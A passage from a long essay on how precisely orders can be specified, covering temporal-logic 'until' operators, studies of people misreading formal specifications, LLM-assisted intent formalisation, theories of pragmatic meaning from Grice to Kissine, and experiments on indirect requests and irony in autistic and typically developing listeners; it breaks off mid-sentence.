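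Most people who gave this order would probably want the weak version. But a cook who says "Stir the sauce until it thickens" wants the sauce to thicken, so an assistant who stirred a thin sauce for ever would not have done what the cook wanted. Both orders use the word "until", so whoever writes the formula has to choose between U and W using what they know about gates, sauces and the people who give orders about them.

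Neither formula requires the gate to open. Somebody who wants it closed until the truck arrives presumably wants the truck to get in, but this is only an implicature. To require the gate to open, they have to write something like c U (t and not c).

| What happens | c U t | c W t | c U (t and not c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck arrives, then the gate opens for it | true | true | true |
| The truck arrives and the gate never opens | true | true | false |
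| The truck never comes and the gate never opens | false | true | false |
| The gate opens before the truck arrives | false | false | false |

Unlike the English sentence, each formula gives a definite answer for every row. This is an advantage as long as the person who wrote the formula knows which column they chose.

### How well people read and write formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL). Nobody mentioned the mistake, although some of the audience knew the logic. The researchers then ran four rounds of tests over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another, and software picked out those that caused the most disagreement. The researchers built the later tests from these questions and gave them to 57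 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had met LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights, but those in the last round were about a toy-like locomotive.

| Group | Wrong answers, English into LTL | Wrong answers, LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
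| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

The higher error rates are for writing formulas, which somebody giving an order has to do. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always", so that a rule meant for all time applied only to a single moment. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 also confused strong and weak "until" at some point, as did two of the researchers. Others believed that "Red until Green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on. This is the natural reading of the English, and it matches the third formula in the gate example.

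Some of the wrong answers were reasonable readings of the question. When asked to formalise a sentence saying that the blue light "will turn on", some students required the light to go from off to on, but the researchers would also have accepted a light that was already on. In the second round, 18 of the 285 answers did this. The English was ambiguous, and the students, without noticing, chose a reading the researchers hadn't intended and formalised it exactly. Other students assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions it. People make the same assumption about ordinary orders, since someone told to switch on the red light will leave the blue one alone. LTL has no such default, so anything a formula doesn't constrain can change freely.

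The study also gives some support to Dijkstra's warning about borrowed English words. The students' software used "after" for the X operator, which applies to one statement. Many English speakers expect "after" to join two statements, and some students wrote it that way. The software treated a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted their formulas but gave them a meaning the students hadn't intended. When Greenman and colleagues reported this, the language's maintainers agreed to stop treating spaces that way.

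The tests used small, abstract formulas. The students were all at one university and had no tool to check what their formulas meant. Someone with a real gate and a simulator might do better, although real specifications are longer.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on a task closer to approving an order. They used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with measured quantities and time limits, which can state, for example, that a height stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. The 62 participants, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, judged 30 cases each. Each case paired a position in a capture-the-flag game on a grid with a specification for the blue team. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan would meet it and lose.

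On average, participants got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants did tend to call specifications valid, so they were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about the ones that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A sensible person could approve "Empty the shed by Friday" as a complete specification in the same way, by picturing somebody carrying boxes to the garage.

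The symbols don't seem to have been the main problem. The specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees, and participants liked the English best but were not significantly more accurate with it. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

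Engineers who spend years with one system would presumably do better, since the game was new to everyone and even experts in logic rarely practise checking specifications. Still, people overlooked bad formulas much as Dijkstra expected them to overlook bad English, which counts against half of what he believed. He was right about the other half, that formal notation lets a machine check each step of a calculation.

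### Giving the translation to a machine

A language model can write the formula instead. It can also write the program, and a separate checker can then prove that the program meets the formula. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes work towards such a system for people who can't program. The user describes a task in English, such as "create a file at /some/path", and gets a program with a guarantee of correctness.

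Let I be the set of programs the user would accept and S the set that satisfies the formal specification. The proof shows that the program is in S, but unless S lies entirely inside I, it doesn't show that the user would accept the program. The request for a file doesn't mention what the file should contain, who may read it, or what to do if a file already exists at that path. A faithful translation leaves all this open too, so S includes programs that overwrite the user's old file. The paper acknowledges that a description may leave out some of what the user wants, and its guarantee assumes that the formalisation is right.

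Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the main obstacle is checking that the specification matches what the user wants. For example, a user might ask for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the program could keep one copy of the 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or remove both copies and return [1, 3, 4]. Either version is easy to state in logic, and a program can meet either one perfectly. Only the user knows which is right, and Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

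Lahiri does describe ways to get more out of the user's answers. One is to test a specification on a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. A good specification should accept those outputs and reject altered ones. Lahiri applied this test to a specification that GPT-4 had written for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The test showed that an empty list always satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result. The repaired version still doesn't constrain order, so it accepts both [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The test exposes this only if someone includes a reordered output among the altered ones.

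Another approach is to show people cases instead of formulas. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from one request, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user about it. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder. The study was small and the programming problems were short, but the size of the effect fits with the difficulty people have in reading formulas, since a single case is much easier to judge than a statement about all cases.

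*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous driving situations into signal temporal logic. The researchers used a tool that generates an example of behaviour satisfying a given formula. Although they knew logic well, the examples helped them see where a formula differed from what they had meant.

TiCoder can find an ambiguity only if its candidates differ on it. If every candidate plan for the shed took the contents to the tip, it would not ask about the photographs. The candidates come from language models, which choose between readings according to what people have usually meant in their training text. That is something like a generic speaker model, so the translation relies on knowledge about speakers even when carrying out the formula does not.

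This arrangement might still suit a behaviourist genie. A translator with human models could turn a vague task into a precise one, which Kumar and Garrabrant thought hard to automate without such models, and the genie would receive a formula but no information about the person. But the translator would then have the knowledge of people that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. Somebody would also have to approve its formulas, and the capture-the-flag results suggest that this person would tend to approve them.

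### Fixed vocabularies and open ones

Exact languages have worked best where people agreed beforehand on what there is to talk about. Since 1990, engineers at Ford have written assembly instructions in a controlled language called SLANG, with sentences such as "OBTAIN ENGINE BLOCK HEATER ASSEMBLY FROM STOCK". Kuhn explains that the company's software can use these instructions to list parts, calculate labour times and translate the text for plants abroad. The language gets the lowest score for expressiveness, but that hardly matters on an assembly line. Lahiri describes a system called 3DGen that turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into exact specifications, then used these to produce programs that read the formats and are proved correct. The descriptions were technical standards, so their writers had already tried to leave nothing out, and each program only had to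 read a data format.

At Ford and in air traffic control, the unstated conditions are much the same every day, so someone can deal with them once, when setting up the vocabulary. "Obtain" at Ford stands for a routine the workers know. Air traffic control has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns for the same reason. Even there, pilots and controllers can switch to full English when no pattern fits, and those unusual situations are presumably the ones where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

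A household has no such list of patterns. Suppose the woman with the shed learns LTL, or has a translator, and writes e for "the shed is empty" and f for "it is Friday". Her order could become (not f) U e, which requires the shed to be empty at some moment no later than the start of Friday. This settles one ambiguity, since "by Friday" might also have meant by the end of the day. It doesn't settle whether the shelves are part of the contents, because LTL defines "until" and "not" but somebody still has to decide which states of a real shed count as e. Kuhn set this problem aside when he scored languages for precision, on the grounds that it affects formal and natural languages alike.

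The formula also allows the machine to empty the shed on Tuesday and put everything back on Wednesday. The woman might not notice this by reading the formula, but a program could find the sequence and show it to her, and she would see at once what was wrong. She has no comparable way to search an order in English for loopholes. However, the program can build its examples only from the symbols it has, so it will never show her a fire if nobody has given it a symbol for one.

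## Does understanding language require recognising what the speaker intends?

A machine that takes orders in ordinary English has to do some of the interpreting itself. Many philosophers and linguists think interpretation requires working out what the speaker intends. If they are right, a behaviourist genie may lack an ability it needs to understand everyday instructions.

"Can you close the window?" and "It's cold in here" are useful test sentences. Suppose a woman sitting in a cold kitchen says one of them to somebody standing next to the open window. Taken literally, the first is a question about the listener's abilities and the second is a report on the temperature, but either would usually get the window closed.

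Harris (2016), in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is what fixes the meaning of an utterance, for example what makes it true that a speaker asked for the window to be closed. The second is what a listener has to compute to work out that meaning, which is a question for psychology.

### Grice on meaning and inference

Grice's account of meaning, from 1957, is about what fixes it. As Jacob explains in *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Grice thought that a speaker who means something has three connected intentions:

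- She intends to give the listener a new belief, or a new desire or intention to act.
- She intends the listener to recognise that she intends this.
- She intends this recognition to play a major part in producing the effect.

If the woman secretly turned off the heating so that the listener would feel cold and close the window, she would be influencing the listener's mind without meaning anything by it, because she would not want the listener to recognise her plan. People can also mean something without using words. Grice said that if his college stopped his salary he would accuse it of ruining him, but if it cut his salary by one pound he might accuse it of insulting him. Losing a pound does no harm, so the cut can hurt him only if he recognises the intention behind it.

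Grice also had a theory of how listeners work out what a speaker means from her words. He thought people in conversation normally follow a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute whatever the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He set out what this involves in four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation needs, and no more.
- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
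- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

These are rules for making statements. Grice thought they would extend to questions and requests but didn't work out how. Harris applies the theory to a customer who asks a waiter "Can I have the french toast?", and similar reasoning works for the window example.

1. Taken literally, the woman is asking whether the listener is able to close the window.
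2. She can see the listener standing next to it with both hands free, so she already knows the answer.
3. She is presumably being cooperative, and a cooperative speaker doesn't waste time on questions she can answer herself.
4. So she must have some other reason for speaking.
5. Cold air is coming in, closing the window would stop it, and she probably wants to be warmer.
6. She knows the listener can work this out, and she has done nothing to prevent it.
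7. So she means that the listener should close the window.

Apart from the literal meaning and the cold air, everything in this derivation is about what the speaker knows, wants or is trying to do. "It's cold in here" needs much the same reasoning, because the listener can feel the cold too, so the speaker can hardly be telling them something new.

The listener's conclusion that the speaker wants the window closed is only the best explanation of her question so far. She can cancel it by adding that she doesn't, and is just asking whether the listener's shoulder has healed. The listener then looks for a different explanation, as people do when someone they thought was going to the kitchen for a snack walks straight through it.

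### A shorter route to the same conclusion

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory (1986) keeps Grice's idea that understanding means recognising an intention, but needs much less reasoning. They reduced his three intentions to two. The speaker has an informative intention, to make it plain that something is the case or would be desirable, and a communicative intention, to make it plain that she has the informative one. Someone who recognises that the woman wants the window closed has understood her, even if they refuse to close it.

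Sperber and Wilson replaced Grice's maxims with a single expectation, that what a speaker says will be relevant enough to be worth the listener's attention. An utterance is more relevant if it leads to more useful conclusions, and less relevant if it takes more effort to process. The listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is relevant enough.

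According to Origgi and Sperber's *Evolution, Communication and the Proper Function of Language*, only the conclusion of the listener's inference needs to be about the speaker's intention. For "It's cold in here", the premises could be that the room is cold, that the window is open and that closing it would help. The listener concludes that the speaker means the window should be closed. "Can you close the window?" is easier to interpret because it mentions the window and the action.

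Origgi and Sperber use a one-word command to show how much a listener has to infer. Julia puts a piece of cheesecake in front of Henry and says "Eat!" This could be permission, encouragement or an order. They think that the imperative form indicates only that the action is desirable in some way, and that Henry infers the rest. He could satisfy the literal meaning without understanding her, for example by eating a crumb, or by taking the cheesecake home, freezing it and eating it a month later.

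Origgi and Sperber also describe a version with two guests. Henry says the cheesecake looks delicious, and Paul sneers "Cheesecake again!" Henry is looking at Paul when he hears Julia say "Eat!", and he takes her to be talking to Paul, though he knows she wants them both to eat. They take this to show that listeners can separate what a speaker wants from what she is communicating. A simpler listener might reach the same interpretation by using a rule that people encourage whoever seems reluctant.

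The expectation of relevance applies to speakers in general, so a listener who relies on it has something like a generic speaker model. The listener doesn't need to know anything about Julia in particular, though such knowledge could affect which interpretation comes to mind first.

### Millikan: hearing the world through words

The philosopher Ruth Millikan denies that listeners normally think about speakers' intentions. She has called speech "a form of direct perception of whatever speech is about". Rain sounds different on a roof, on snow and on water, and in her view, hearing someone say in English that it is raining is another way of hearing the rain.

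Her theory depends on what signs are for. She defines a thing's function as the effect that explains why people or nature keep reproducing it. People keep making screwdrivers because they turn screws, and they keep using imperatives because other people often comply. One of her examples is the American custom of raising a flag on a mailbox to show that there is mail to collect. The postman sees the flag and takes the mail without having to consider what the householder believes.

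The same sign can have different meanings in different places. If quail leave certain tracks in one wood and pheasants leave identical tracks in the next, an animal has to know which wood it is in to tell which bird made them. Millikan thinks that listeners do something similar with words, using the context to recognise which family of past uses an utterance belongs to. In a kitchen, "Can you close the window?" would presumably belong to a family of requests, but in a physiotherapist's clinic it might belong to a family of questions about movement. On her account, listeners think about the speaker's intentions mainly when something interrupts the normal flow of conversation.

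A behaviourist genie could work this way. It would have more trouble with "It's cold in here", because the function of a statement is to produce a belief. The listener would come to believe that the kitchen is cold, and might close the window because of the cold. The woman would get what she wanted without anyone recognising a request.

Jacob points out that commands are a problem for the comparison with perception. When someone asks for the window to be closed, it is still open, so there is no closed window to perceive. He suggests Millikan could say that to understand a request is to form the intention to do what was asked, but he leaves open whether she would accept this.

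If listeners turned speech directly into beliefs and desires, understanding an order would be hard to separate from obeying it. Origgi and Sperber compare such listeners to people under hypnosis, whom any speaker could exploit. Millikan answers that speakers and listeners mostly have the same interests, and that cooperation usually benefits everyone. Jacob adds that she could also say that a sign can fail to perform its function, so a refused order is still an order. This doesn't explain how the listener decides to refuse. A machine that strangers can talk to would need some way to decide, though it might be enough to check who gave the order and what carrying it out would do.

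Origgi and Sperber's main objection is that there would have to be too many families. "Eat!" can give permission, encouragement or an order, but it can also be a joke about a very thick glass of stout. If each use needs its own family, almost every expression is ambiguous many times over. Millikan wrote that hearers find the right family "by one means or another", and Origgi and Sperber replied that the only plausible accounts of how hearers do this came from Grice's successors.

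That was a reasonable challenge in 2000. Language models can now choose between such readings, but they may also have learned to model speakers, so their success doesn't prove Millikan right.

In some cases, past usage seems to offer little help. Someone in Paris can say "It is raining" on the phone and mean that it is raining in Chicago. "John's book" can be the book he wrote, bought, lost or gave away. Jacob thinks a listener can't work out which meaning is intended without representing what the speaker has in mind. The earlier conversation would often make the meaning clear, but not always, and Millikan herself made an exception for some uses of "this". She described a speaker who considers the listener's viewpoint, and a listener who relies on what they know about each other's knowledge.

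### Lepore and Stone: more convention, less inference

In *Précis of Imagination and Convention*, Lepore and Stone (2016) summarise their book's argument that the rules of language determine much of the meaning that Grice attributed to inference. Their best evidence comes from small differences in wording. "Can I have the French toast?" is a normal way to order breakfast, but "Am I able to have the French toast?" is an odd one, even though the literal meaning is the same. If customers relied on waiters to infer the request from the literal meaning, both should work equally well, so Lepore and Stone conclude that English has a convention of using the first wording to make requests.

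On this account, "Can I have the toast?" has two readings. On one, the speaker is only asking whether she can have the toast. On the other, she is also expressing a preference to have it if the answer is yes. "Can you close the window?" would likewise mean either "Is it possible for you to close it?" or "Is it possible, and if so, I'd like you to." The listener only has to disambiguate the sentence by choosing between these meanings, not construct a new one.

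In a review of *Imagination and Convention*, Clapp objects that such sentences are questions and requests at the same time. Someone who hears "Can you play Chopin's E minor prelude?" can properly reply either "I'd be glad to" or "No, I can't". The two-part reading seems to answer this objection, because it includes the question in the request. Harris, who defends Grice on most points, accepts that requests like the one for French toast are more conventional than Grice's followers have tended to think. A machine could therefore use a rule to interpret one very common kind of polite order, as Attempto does for prepositional phrases, if it could tell which reading applied.

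"It's cold in here" is harder to treat this way. Lepore and Stone's rules for connecting utterances, which they call coherence relations, need an earlier utterance, and there is none if the woman's remark opens the conversation. For example, when one person says "I'm out of gas" and another says "There's a gas station around the corner", the rules make the reply a proposed solution to a problem. Lepore and Stone say in *Semantics, coherence, and intentions* that the same reply could have been a rude refusal in a community with other conventions.

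Their other option is to treat the remark as a hint. In their view, a hint invites the listener to think about something and draw their own conclusions, rather than communicating a particular hidden message. The woman might be equally happy if the listener closed the window, turned up the heating or fetched her a jumper. She couldn't reasonably expect the listener to settle on exactly one of these as her meaning, so, on this argument, she can't have meant just one.

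Harris replies that a listener can still get a hint wrong. He imagines his wife saying "It's 6AM". When he has a flight to catch, she means that he should get up. When he has been up all night writing, she wants an explanation. On a mountain just before dawn, she means that the sun is about to rise. If he took the remark in the second case as congratulations on his night's work, he would have misunderstood her, which is possible only if some interpretations are correct. Someone who hears "It's cold in here" and opens a second window makes the same sort of mistake.

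Harris also thinks the argument about hints proves too much. "Every beer is in the bucket" could be about the beers in the house, those somebody bought or those for the party. The speaker probably has no exact choice in mind, yet she has surely communicated something. But in a separate review of the book, Harris admits that Grice's followers still have to explain what in a speaker's intentions fixes a vague meaning.

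Some ordinary conversations also seem to depend on meanings that no convention supplies. In an example from Simons (2016), *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, one person suggests lunch, the other says "I have to finish this grading," and the first replies, "Oh well. Maybe next time." That reply makes sense only if the second person has declined, but English has no rule that turns a remark about grading into a refusal. Clapp makes a related point about "John is thirsty", which can be a request for a drink or an explanation of why John is waving at the bartender, even though no word in the sentence is ambiguous between the two.

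In answer to other critics, Lepore and Stone discuss a similar exchange, in which someone asks "Have you mailed that letter?" and hears "I'm typing it right now." They suggest that a coherence relation, which they jokingly call Transponding, makes this an answer to a broader question about the state of the letter. The same treatment might work for the grading example. They admit that the account has many gaps, and I worry that it will need a new relation for each new case. In their book they also suggested that listeners may guess at new conventions. Harris objects that guessing which new convention a speaker is using takes roughly the same information and reasoning as guessing what she means. This seems right, and it makes the proposal much less useful for a machine that has to avoid modelling speakers.

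Simons also argues that children learn conventions by recognising what speakers intend. She reports Stone's reply that the evidence concerns ordinary intentions, not the special communicative intentions that Grice defined. She answers that the book denied that anyone could pick out a single intention as the one that fixes meaning, yet learners evidently do.

Lepore and Stone think that the speaker's intention determines which convention is in use, and that recognising intentions helps people to learn a language and recover from misunderstandings. But they deny that this recognition adds content to the meaning of an utterance.

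### Kissine: letting the setting choose

In *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* (2016), the linguist Mikhail Kissine proposes another way that context can affect interpretation. He distinguishes selecting a norm, the standard an acceptable interpretation has to meet, from the processing that the norm then guides. Features of the context select the norm, and these may or may not include what the listener thinks is in the speaker's mind. The listener can then adjust an interpretation to fit the norm without representing anyone's mental states.

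In a physiotherapist's clinic, for example, the setting could select a norm on which questions about movement are questions about ability, so a patient who hears "Can you close the window?" would say how far their arm will go. In a kitchen, it could select one on which a question about an easy, useful action counts as a request. Similarly, "It's cold in here" would be a report from a heating engineer reading a thermometer and a request from a shivering guest to a host. English needs no special rule connecting that sentence to windows, which is an advantage over Lepore and Stone's approach.

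However, the setting may not select a single norm. Suppose the woman in the kitchen is making pastry, which is easier to handle when it is cold. Her "It's cold in here" could then be a satisfied remark, and closing the window would annoy her. A listener might work this out from the dough on the table and some knowledge of baking, neither of which is a fact about her mind. But if she likes cold rooms and nothing in the kitchen shows it, the listener would need to know something about her. Kissine's model allows for this, because in it theory of mind can help to select the norm, but is optional. Experiments with children and autistic people are one way to find out how often listeners can manage without it.

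### From what fixes meaning to what a listener computes

Harris argues that what fixes a meaning has consequences for how it is computed. People learn conventions in a limited time, so a finite set of rules must be enough to state them, and a program could apply those rules. But almost any fact could be evidence of what someone intends. If an intention fixes a meaning, finding the meaning means recognising the intention, which requires the listener to make open-ended inferences about the speaker's mind.

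The last step is doubtful. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, but a vending machine accepts genuine notes nearly every time by checking only things like their size and ink. Similarly, the woman's intention may make "It's cold in here" a request, but the listener could identify it as one from the words, the temperature and the open window. The listener may need to draw on all sorts of facts, as Harris says, but they don't all have to be about her mind.

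Grice seems to have left room for this. He accepted that people may grasp an implicature intuitively, and required only that an argument could replace the intuition. A waiter who has heard "Can I have the french toast?" thousands of times may go straight to the kitchen, even though he could reconstruct the seven steps if asked. Simons also stresses that Grice's analysis of meaning in terms of intentions was not an account of how listeners interpret utterances.

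Even if conventions fixed meaning, a listener may still have to think about the speaker to understand a sentence. "I saw her duck under the table" has two conventional readings, one about a bird and one about somebody crouching. Harris suggests it might help the listener to know whether the speaker spends her time with animal lovers or is a schoolteacher in 1953 who has been running nuclear drills.

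Origgi and Sperber would say that a listener who closes the window only because it is cold hasn't understood the woman, because understanding her means recognising what she meant. This matters in practice because a listener who can't represent what a speaker means may have trouble with jokes, or with an order meant for somebody else. However, the representation can be very simple. Origgi and Sperber think Henry can register that Julia means he should eat without spelling out what "means" involves. A machine that did only this would attribute an instruction to a person, which requires far less than the detailed model of a mind that Yudkowsky wanted to rule out.

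Facts about the world can even reveal some slips of the tongue. Simons describes a phone call in which her father praised his grandson Alon's kung fu performance. She knew he meant Isaac, since Isaac does kung fu and Alon doesn't, and she could carry on talking about Isaac. A machine with a record of which boy did kung fu could make the same correction without a model of her father.

The vending machine fails when a banknote has the right size and ink but is forged. A listener faces a similar problem with the woman who calls her garage "the shed", because her words and the presence of a real shed in the garden both suggest the wrong building. If a machine empties the real shed, the garage will still be full when the painters arrive on Friday, whichever theory of meaning is correct. The machine has misunderstood the order if her intentions fix its meaning, but if conventions fix it, the machine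 has understood correctly and she has used the wrong word.

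## What do people understand without reasoning about the speaker's mind?

Some psychologists study people who tend to struggle with certain tests of reasoning about beliefs, including very young children and many autistic people, to see whether they still understand what a speaker leaves unsaid. Others study adults who pass such tests easily, to see whether they use that reasoning when they follow an instruction.

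Experiments have found that autistic people understand some unsaid meanings without trouble. They would have trouble with all such meanings if autism were a lack of theory of mind, as many researchers described it for decades, and if understanding unsaid meanings always took theory of mind. However, the experiments don't show how people manage with no theory of mind at all, because autistic people do have one.

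### "He has no hat"

In *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts*, Kissine, Cano-Chervel and colleagues (2015) watched children dress a Mr Potato Head, a toy with detachable hats, glasses and noses. They tested 15 autistic children aged 7 to 12 and 20 typically developing children aged about three. They chose three-year-olds for comparison because most children fail false-belief tests until they are nearly four, although they may have a simpler grasp of other minds earlier.

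All the children heard the same French sentence three times.

1. The adult playing with the child says "Oh! He has no hat on!" The sentence is a statement and doesn't mention doing anything, so a child who adds a hat has gone beyond the literal reading. But the child might reach for a hat on hearing the word "hat".
2. While the child dresses a second toy, another adult, who is sitting at a desk with her back to them, says the same words over a magazine. She seems to be commenting on a picture. A child who leaves the hats alone was not just reacting to a word in the first phase, but may not have noticed the second adult.
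3. The first adult walks over, looks at the magazine and agrees that he has no hat on. The speaker and the words are now the same as in the first phase, so a child who still leaves the hats alone is not treating everything this adult says as a request.

All 15 autistic children and 13 of the 20 younger children added the hat in the first phase (some children heard "glasses" instead of "hat"). Most of those who had complied then left the hats alone in the other two phases, though the younger ones made more mistakes when the first adult spoke.

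A child could pass the last two phases by ignoring everything said outside the game. Kissine and colleagues accept this, but point out that the child would still have to work out from non-verbal cues which remarks belonged to the game. The comparison between the groups is less informative, because the autistic children were about five years older and had larger vocabularies, and a three-year-old may understand a request but not want an adult interfering. The experiment also didn't test theory of mind, so it can't show whether children who reasoned better about beliefs also understood the request better.

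### Grass that is hard to remember

Marocchini, Di Paola and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism*, addressed both weaknesses. They compared 14 autistic children with 28 typically developing children of the same age and 19 younger ones. All the children took a false-belief test, and those who passed took a harder one. In the main task, an adult tried to copy a drawing of a farm without looking at it, and the child helped by describing it. The adult asked for colours using direct questions, indirect requests and hints. Each child heard four of each kind, so the maximum score for each was 4.

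| Group | "What color is the grass?" | "I don't remember the color of the grass" | "The color of the grass is hard to remember" | False-belief score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing, 9–12 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| Autistic, 9–12 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 3.14 | 0.85 |
| Typically developing, 5–6 | 3.32 | 3.58 | 3.26 | 0.63 |

The autistic children responded to hints about as well as other children their age, despite lower false-belief scores. Among the older typically developing children, those with better theory-of-mind skills also did better with hints. The autistic children showed no such link and may have reached the same answers in a different way.

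A listener could take a shortcut by naming a colour on hearing the word "color". The Potato Head study had a phase to rule out this kind of shortcut, but the farm game did not. Oddly, the autistic children did worst with the direct questions, and Marocchini and colleagues suggest that the children's attention may have wandered. The link between theory of mind and hints is also tentative. It depends on one of 26 terms in a statistical model, with a p-value of 0.03, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong among 26. But the researchers had expected the link to be clearest with hints.

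### Requests and irony

A stronger test compares two kinds of unsaid meaning in the same people. *Selective Pragmatic Impairment in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Deliens, Papastamou and colleagues, 2018) did this with 24 autistic people aged 15 to 52 and 24 others matched for age and gender. The two groups had almost the same average IQ. The paper sets out what four theories predicted for the autistic group.

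| Theory | "Can you…?" requests | "Is it possible to…?" requests | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsaid meanings are difficult | difficulty | difficulty | difficulty |
| Only meanings tied to a set phrase are easy | no difficulty | difficulty | difficulty |
| Meanings are easy if the listener can find them from their own viewpoint | no difficulty | no difficulty | difficulty |
| Autism brings no specific difficulty with unsaid meanings | no difficulty | no difficulty | no difficulty |

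The third is Kissine's theory. Psychologists call interpretation from the listener's own viewpoint egocentric, a term that has nothing to do with selfishness.

In the request task, participants saw a grid of coloured shapes above "yes" and "no" buttons. They heard sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" When the move was possible, they could click "yes", treating the sentence as a question, or move the circle, treating it as a request. French speakers use their equivalent of "Can you…?" mostly to make requests and that of "Is it possible to…?" mostly to ask questions.

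The autistic group and the comparison group treated "Can you…?" as a request equally often, roughly half the time according to *Pragmatics and mind reading* (Mazzarella and Noveck, 2021). The comparison group moved the shape less often when the wording was "Is it possible to…?", but the autistic group did not. Neither result fits the idea that autistic people keep to literal meanings. In both groups, people who moved a shape hardly looked at the buttons, which suggests that, unlike the listener in Grice's derivation, they didn't start by considering the literal question.

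The groups did differ in other ways. Autistic participants who answered "yes" to "Can you…?" took about four seconds longer than they did with an ordinary question. Mazzarella and Noveck think this could mean that they had noticed the ambiguity. Deliens and colleagues excluded four autistic participants from this analysis, which left 20.

The irony task used 36 short videos. In one, a woman or man tells George they know he likes football and really doesn't like basketball, then asks whether he would like to play with the basketball. George replies, "Yes, you know how much I like basketball!" The viewer clicks on the ball George really wants. In other versions he is sincere. The clues to irony varied, so viewers could not always rely on a sarcastic voice or expression.

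Both groups did about equally well with sincere replies. With ironic ones, the autistic group's odds of choosing correctly were a little under half those of the comparison group. Their accuracy was close to 50 per cent, which is what guessing between the two objects would give, but this average could hide large differences between individuals, and knowing what George liked improved accuracy in both groups. These figures would put the comparison group's accuracy with ironic replies at roughly 68 per cent, so irony was far from easy for them either.

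That last result also shows a weakness in the task. A viewer who has heard that George prefers football can choose the right ball by remembering this and ignoring his reply. But the autistic group did worse than the comparison group even in the videos that included this information, so a lack of it can't fully explain their worse performance.

Overall, the results fit Kissine's theory best. A child can work out how to respond to "He has no hat" from the toy, the game and the hats on the table, and listeners take "Can you…?" as a request out of long habit. But a listener who doesn't consider what George believes will get the wrong answer from his "yes". Recognising irony also usually requires some idea of what the speaker thinks the listener knows, because an ironic speaker, unlike a liar, expects the listener to realise that the words are false.

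### The wrong tape

Adults who can reason about other people's beliefs don't always do so. In experiments by the psychologist Boaz Keysar and his colleagues, a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a grid of objects. Screens hid some objects from the director, and the participant could see which ones. The director, who was working with the researchers, might say "move the tape" when a cassette tape was in full view and a roll of sticky tape was behind a screen. The director couldn't mean the roll, because he didn't know it was there.

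*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* (Hawkins and Goodman, 2016) reports that 71 per cent of participants in the 2003 version of Keysar and his colleagues' experiment tried to move an object hidden from the speaker at least once. Each participant heard four instructions that fit the hidden object, and participants tried to move it in 30 per cent of all cases. They never did so when it didn't fit the description. Keysar and his colleagues concluded that adults start from their own viewpoint and need effort to correct for someone else's. *Error rate on the director's task* (Legg, Olivier and colleagues, 2017) also reports that people make mistakes by responding to what they themselves can see.

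Hawkins and Goodman suspected that the script partly caused the errors. A real speaker who knows that some objects are hidden from her will usually add detail, so a listener who hears only "the tape" may reasonably choose whatever fits that description best. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, tested this online with 116 pairs. Listeners chose the hidden object 51 per cent of the time when directors had to use Keysar's wording, and 20 per cent of the time when directors could choose their own. Directors who chose their own wording wrote things like "the clear audio cassette tape", even when they could see only one tape. With practice, errors across both conditions fell from 43 per cent on the first such instruction to 30 per cent on the fourth.

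Hawkins and Goodman had earlier attributed these mistakes to theory of mind, because listeners make them by expecting speakers to be helpful. But a listener could expect this without thinking about this particular director. The expectation might be only a habit learned from many conversations, or what a generic speaker model would predict. Most of the remaining errors came from three of the eight sets of objects. In one of these, both objects were hairbrushes, and the director could not know which details would tell them apart. Listeners could still have avoided every error by ignoring whatever was behind a screen, which requires knowing where the screens are but no reasoning about beliefs.

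### When the speaker knows something different

Keysar's experiments with screens suggest that the line between requests and irony is in the wrong place. A listener can misunderstand even a direct order like "Move the tape" by overlooking what the speaker can see. Katsos (2021), in *The Implicature and Perspective-Taking Task*, argues that the situation matters, not the type of utterance. If speaker and listener know and want much the same things, the listener can usually choose whatever interpretation makes sense from their own viewpoint, but otherwise the listener may need to take the difference into account.

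Katsos and his colleagues tested this with 33 six-year-olds, all of whom had passed false-belief tests. Each child heard "Pick the card with pears".

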